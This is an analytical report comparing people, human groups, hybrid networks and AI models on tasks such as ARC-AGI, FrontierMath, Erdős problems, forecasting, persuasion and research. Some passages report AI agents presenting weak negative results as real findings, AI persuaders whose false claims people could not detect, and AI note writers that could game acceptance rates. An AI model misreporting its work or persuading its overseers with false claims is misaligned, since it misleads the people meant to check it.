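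By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day. A day of an agent's running time isn't equivalent to a day of a person's work, so the ratio doesn't mean OpenAI has quadrupled its workforce. The company says overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures. Researchers also posted fewer requests for technical help to their colleagues, which bears directly on overhead. They were apparently asking agents instead, so some links between people may have turned into links between a person and a model.

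Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they used to. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

In a reply to a post about this figure, Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, imagines a researcher who spends half their time coding and whose projects all need coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. If these assumptions are roughly right, an eightfold rise means that much of the code is for things that weren't worth writing before. Another contributor described testing more ideas than before but finding good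 ones about as often.

METR (2026), an outside review of Anthropic's February risk report, thought the evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research. Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR criticized for its sample size, the way it framed its questions and the known difficulty of getting people to judge such effects accurately. The 2025 trial in which programmers slowed down while believing they had sped up supports that last concern.

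In September 2026 Anthropic found that it had seen no sustained twofold acceleration, but that may already be out of date. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November, estimated that progress had about doubled. METR added that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. If the estimate is right, the effect is large but still far smaller than the rise in code or in the number of agents. That would fit what happened on GitHub, where gains shrank at each step towards a finished product.

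### AI writers on Community Notes

Outside software development, the social network X runs a public network of people and AI systems. Its Community Notes are short corrections or explanations that appear under misleading posts. Volunteers wrote all the notes until 2025, when X began letting AI systems write them too. People still rate both kinds of notes, and their ratings determine which ones the public sees.

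A simple majority isn't enough, because a large political faction could then push through any note it liked. X's published algorithm instead estimates each rating as

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software works out all of these quantities from past ratings, without anyone having to state their politics. If a note is popular only with people on one side, the last term accounts for that popularity, and the note gets little credit for helpfulness. To score well, it has to appeal to people who usually disagree. This is a form of pooling, but it rewards agreement between different groups instead of just counting favorable ratings.

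Models do the quicker work of writing notes while people still judge them, so human review can become the bottleneck, as in code review. As an invented example, suppose a note takes three hours to write and another nine to collect enough ratings. An AI that writes it in a minute cuts the total wait from twelve hours to about nine, and an even faster AI would barely help. If AI writers also double the number of notes while volunteers do the same amount of rating, each note collects ratings half as fast, and the wait rises to about eighteen hours. AI writers could still shorten the wait if they wrote better notes or covered posts that volunteers ignored.

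The share of AI notes that are accepted is therefore a poor measure of whether they help. AI writers could raise that share by choosing easy posts, or lower it while still adding many useful notes. A fairer test would randomly assign some posts to human writers only and others to both human and AI writers, then compare how many posts in each group got an accepted note and how long it took. X controls who may write notes on which posts, so it could run this test more easily than most companies. Acceptance would still show only that people with different views found a note helpful, so someone would have to check separately whether it was true.

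## The same problems given to people, networks and one model

A full comparison would give the same problems to people working alone, a group of people, a hybrid network and one language model. Researchers often test two or three of these and usually leave out the hybrid network.

### Puzzles that somebody can always solve

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 paid volunteers from many professions solved 66% of the grids they attempted. No model scored above 3% in May 2025, but single models have since passed 90% and now easily beat the average human on this test.

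Each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people, but the researchers had already dropped any puzzle that fewer than two people could at least partly solve. The apparent group score of 100% therefore mostly reflects how they chose the puzzles.

It also isn't a group's score, because nobody had to choose between rival answers. For example, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private set of 100 older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and together solved all of them. One person missed three, the other missed two, and they disagreed on those five. If they had settled each disagreement by coin toss, their joint answers would have averaged 97.5%, the same as the average of their separate scores. To score 100%, they would have had to recognise the right answer all five times.

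They might have managed it, because anyone can test a proposed rule on the example grids. Voting could also work in a larger group. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that about ten people tried each public ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, and that for more than 90% of the puzzles, at least three of them found the solution. Three correct answers would win a vote if the seven wrong answers were all different, but would lose if four people chose the same wrong rule. These figures count only the people who solved each puzzle, so we don't know what a group would score.

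### A contest between teams and a model

*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a 2025 contest at MIT. Epoch AI invited about forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and specialists, who formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours to solve 23 difficult problems and could use the internet but not generative AI.

The average team solved 19% of the problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, a difference of less than one problem. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team got right, but again, no group had to pick the right answers out from the wrong ones. Solving the most problems also didn't necessarily earn a team the most points, because advanced problems counted double and teams got a bonus for covering more subjects.

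A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the same five problems as o4-mini, so asking both models would have been no better than asking one. Each of the five was also solved by at least one human team. A single team could still have gained from using either model, but the contest banned AI, so Epoch AI didn't test this. It didn't test people working alone either. Both models are now long out of date, so the contest mainly shows that a model had caught up with strong human teams on these problems by 2025.

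### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has a website that lists 1,217 mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. AI companies and amateurs with AI tools have been working through the unsolved ones.

Some early claims of success were wrong. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive said GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Later results were more reliable. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture, which Bloom helped verify. That August, OpenAI announced ten more advances, which according to Quanta Magazine included solutions to three more of Erdős's problems.

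Such announcements make it hard to tell whether people improve on a model working alone, because companies rarely say how much people guided the model or how many attempts failed. A case from a separate list of open problems is more informative. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price first got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Three models then solved the same problem in Epoch AI's standard set-up, at least some of the time. Barreto and Price deserve credit for trying the problem first, but the models didn't seem to need their guidance.

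Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more systematic test in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult, all still open in August 2026. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but not the internet.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. The two solutions took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247, but including failed attempts, Astra cost about $10,000 per conjecture solved. With extra attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five conjectures, but all the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved.

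The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A program from the organisation that develops Lean checked each proof and accepted it only if it proved exactly the conjecture as stated. Somebody still had to check that the Lean statement meant the same as the original problem. For 50 of the conjectures, Epoch AI used existing statements from a library that Google DeepMind maintains, and Bloom reviewed the other 18. He also wrote informal explanations of the solutions, but he and Adamczewski say mathematicians haven't properly "digested" them yet.

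A model could also find a correct argument and run out of money before translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite.

Astra's two solutions don't show that it beat mathematicians, because Bloom picked only problems that nobody had solved, which guaranteed mathematicians a score of zero. ARC-AGI-2 has the opposite bias, since people collectively get a perfect score on a test that includes only puzzles people can solve. A fair contest would give mathematicians, with and without models, the same time and money as Astra.

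In the two months to 29 October 2026, people and AI systems solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The count includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't show whether mixed teams did better than models alone.

### Forecasting

The venture tournament in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* comes closest to a full comparison. Managers, three investors and the models ranked the same 30 Kickstarter projects by how much money they expected each to raise. Rankings were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Individual people scored between 0.04 and 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, and neither crowds nor mixed teams beat it. The exact scores are uncertain with only 30 projects, but the gap between Gemini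 and the individuals is large.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared people working alone, people with a model, and models alone. The average error was 14.7 for people alone and 5.5 for models alone. People who mostly handed the work to a model averaged 10.4, so they lost some of the model's accuracy when passing on its work. Among people who used a model, those better at seeing other people's perspectives made smaller errors (r = −0.32), while general cognitive ability hardly mattered.

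Professional forecasters are much harder to beat. From January to April 2026, Metaculus gave 99 questions to ten of its professionals and to AI forecasting programs, or bots, which couldn't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero meant that the bots tied with the professionals' median or average forecast, and a negative score meant that they did worse. A team of the leading bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), while a bot team in 2025 scored −20.03. The best single bot in 2026 scored −4.51.

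Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, so pooling seemed to help a little. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined, until performance levelled off at about 50 bots. Metaculus didn't report a team that mixed bots with professionals, although it had the forecasts it needed to build one.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. A developer in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

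The entrants were neither typical people nor necessarily the best forecasters in the world. The Cup rewards people who answer many questions, which can make a bot's rank misleading. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd out of 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

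The categories of people and models overlap here as well. Hindustan Times notes that human forecasters already use AI for research, so some of the people in the Cup were probably small hybrid networks. Some of the best AI forecasters combine several companies' models and have them debate, so they aren't single models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind these specialised systems.

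The AI lead also applies only to some questions. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told the article's author that the systems were probably still worse than top human forecasters at these questions, which are often the ones governments and companies most want answered.

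### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is a change in what somebody thinks, so it doesn't require a correct answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a political position from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with a person or an AI, and then rate it again.

Randomly chosen members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did, and elite competitive debaters shifted them by 8.3. The AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

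The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

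Every persuader argued alone, so there is no score for a team of people or for a debater with an AI assistant. But the results matter for any network whose members talk to each other. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false. A model that is wrong might therefore persuade the people who are supposed to correct it. The effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but a team usually decides on the same day as the discussion.

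### Open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

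They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the money for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction.

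The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the AI reviewers had spotted many of the same problems, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail.

An experienced researcher could probably have caught most of these failures in a short daily meeting, for example by telling the agent to find a better dataset. That makes this a promising task for a hybrid network, but the study didn't include one.

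### What happened in chess

Chess has a much longer record of people working with machines. In 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue defeated him, the former world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and chess programs. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov thought they won because they had a better way of working with their machines.

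The advantage seems to have lasted for some years. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in an open event in 2014, teams of people and programs won 53 games and programs alone won 42, but those totals mean little unless we know how many games each side played. Chess programs have since become far stronger. In high-level correspondence chess, where players may use them, most games now end in draws, which leaves people little room to improve on the programs' play.

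The advantage therefore probably faded in the second half of the 2010s, but the evidence is too thin to name a year. If the 2014 result is a fair guide, people remained useful for about 17 years after a machine beat the world champion. A person can add something to a stronger machine for a while, but we can't infer from chess how long this will last in forecasting or mathematics.

### Time and money

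| Task | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One contest mathematics problem | about 40 minutes | 5 to 20 minutes |
| One message in a political discussion | 95 seconds for 54 words | under 1 second for 294 words |
| One commercial forecast | can take a week and cost over $10,000 | 10 minutes and a few dollars |
| One ARC-AGI-2 grid | 2.3 minutes | no figure |

The 40 minutes is the average time contestants reported for their favourite problem, so it may not be typical. The ARC-AGI-2 time is a median, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a longer average of about five minutes per puzzle. The forecasting prices are for different questions and don't show that the forecasts are equally good. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says a model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

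The model's advantage on the mathematics contest came more from running in parallel than from speed. One copy would have taken between two and eight hours to work through all 23 problems, and the human teams had 4.5 hours. But 23 copies could each take one problem and finish within about 20 minutes. A team of four or five people used 18 to 22 hours of human work to solve four or five problems.

Reading speed limits how much of a model's speed a network can use. A 2019 review by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert put average silent reading at 238 words a minute, so a person needs about 74 seconds to read one of the AI's 294-word messages. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute but type answers much more slowly. The debaters averaged about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. Spoken replies typically start within about a fifth of a second, according to a 2009 study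 of ten languages by Tanya Stivers and colleagues. A fast model can therefore shorten a meeting by preparing material for it, but it can't make people read or talk much faster.

Speed also helps little if the result is unusable. The research agents took six days to do work that had taken the authors months, but the authors rejected the agents' version.

### Does a good network do well at everything?

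The table puts these results side by side. A dash means that the study didn't report a comparable score.

| Task | One person | People together | People with AI | One model or bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 66% | – | – | over 90% |
| Contest mathematics | – | 19% | – | 22% |
| 68 Erdős conjectures | – | 0%, by selection | – | 3% |
| Ranking Kickstarter projects | 0.04 to 0.45 | no better than the model | no better than the model | 0.74 |
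| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 14.7 | – | 10.4 | 5.5 |
| Metaculus questions, compared with professionals | – | 0 | – | −4.5 |
| Shift in political opinion | 4.7 points | – | – | about 13 points |
| Research paper, out of 6 | – | – | – | 1 and 2 |

The model won in both rows that have an entry for people with AI. Two forecasting studies aren't enough to generalise from, and pooled diagnoses from physicians and models showed the opposite result. More importantly, each row involves different people, models and rules, so even if hybrid networks had won every row, the table wouldn't show that any one network was good at all eight tasks.

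The first evidence that groups of people have such a general ability, called the c-factor, came from Woolley and colleagues' 2010 study in *Science*. They gave groups of two to five people tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation, and a single factor explained just over 40% of the variation in scores.

Riedl and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. They concluded that the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills. But Bates and Gupta (2017), in three studies with 312 people, found that members' IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and questioned whether there was a single general factor. The 22-study analysis is the stronger evidence, and it supports a general factor, but the role of individual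 ability is still disputed.

No published study appears to have tested one hybrid network on a similarly broad set of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* covered several kinds of question, but it pooled answers from people and models rather than asking a standing team to work together. The linked groups that scored an "IQ" of 128 attempted only one kind of puzzle.

Such a test would be straightforward to run, though expensive, but finding a c-factor in the results would be harder than with people. The method depends on differences between groups, so it needs dozens of networks. If they all used the same strong model and mostly accepted its answers, their scores would be nearly the same and might vary too little to reveal a general factor, even if every network did well. If some networks trusted the model more than others, a factor might appear that measured only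 how often people accepted the model's answers. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would also have to give every task to the model alone.
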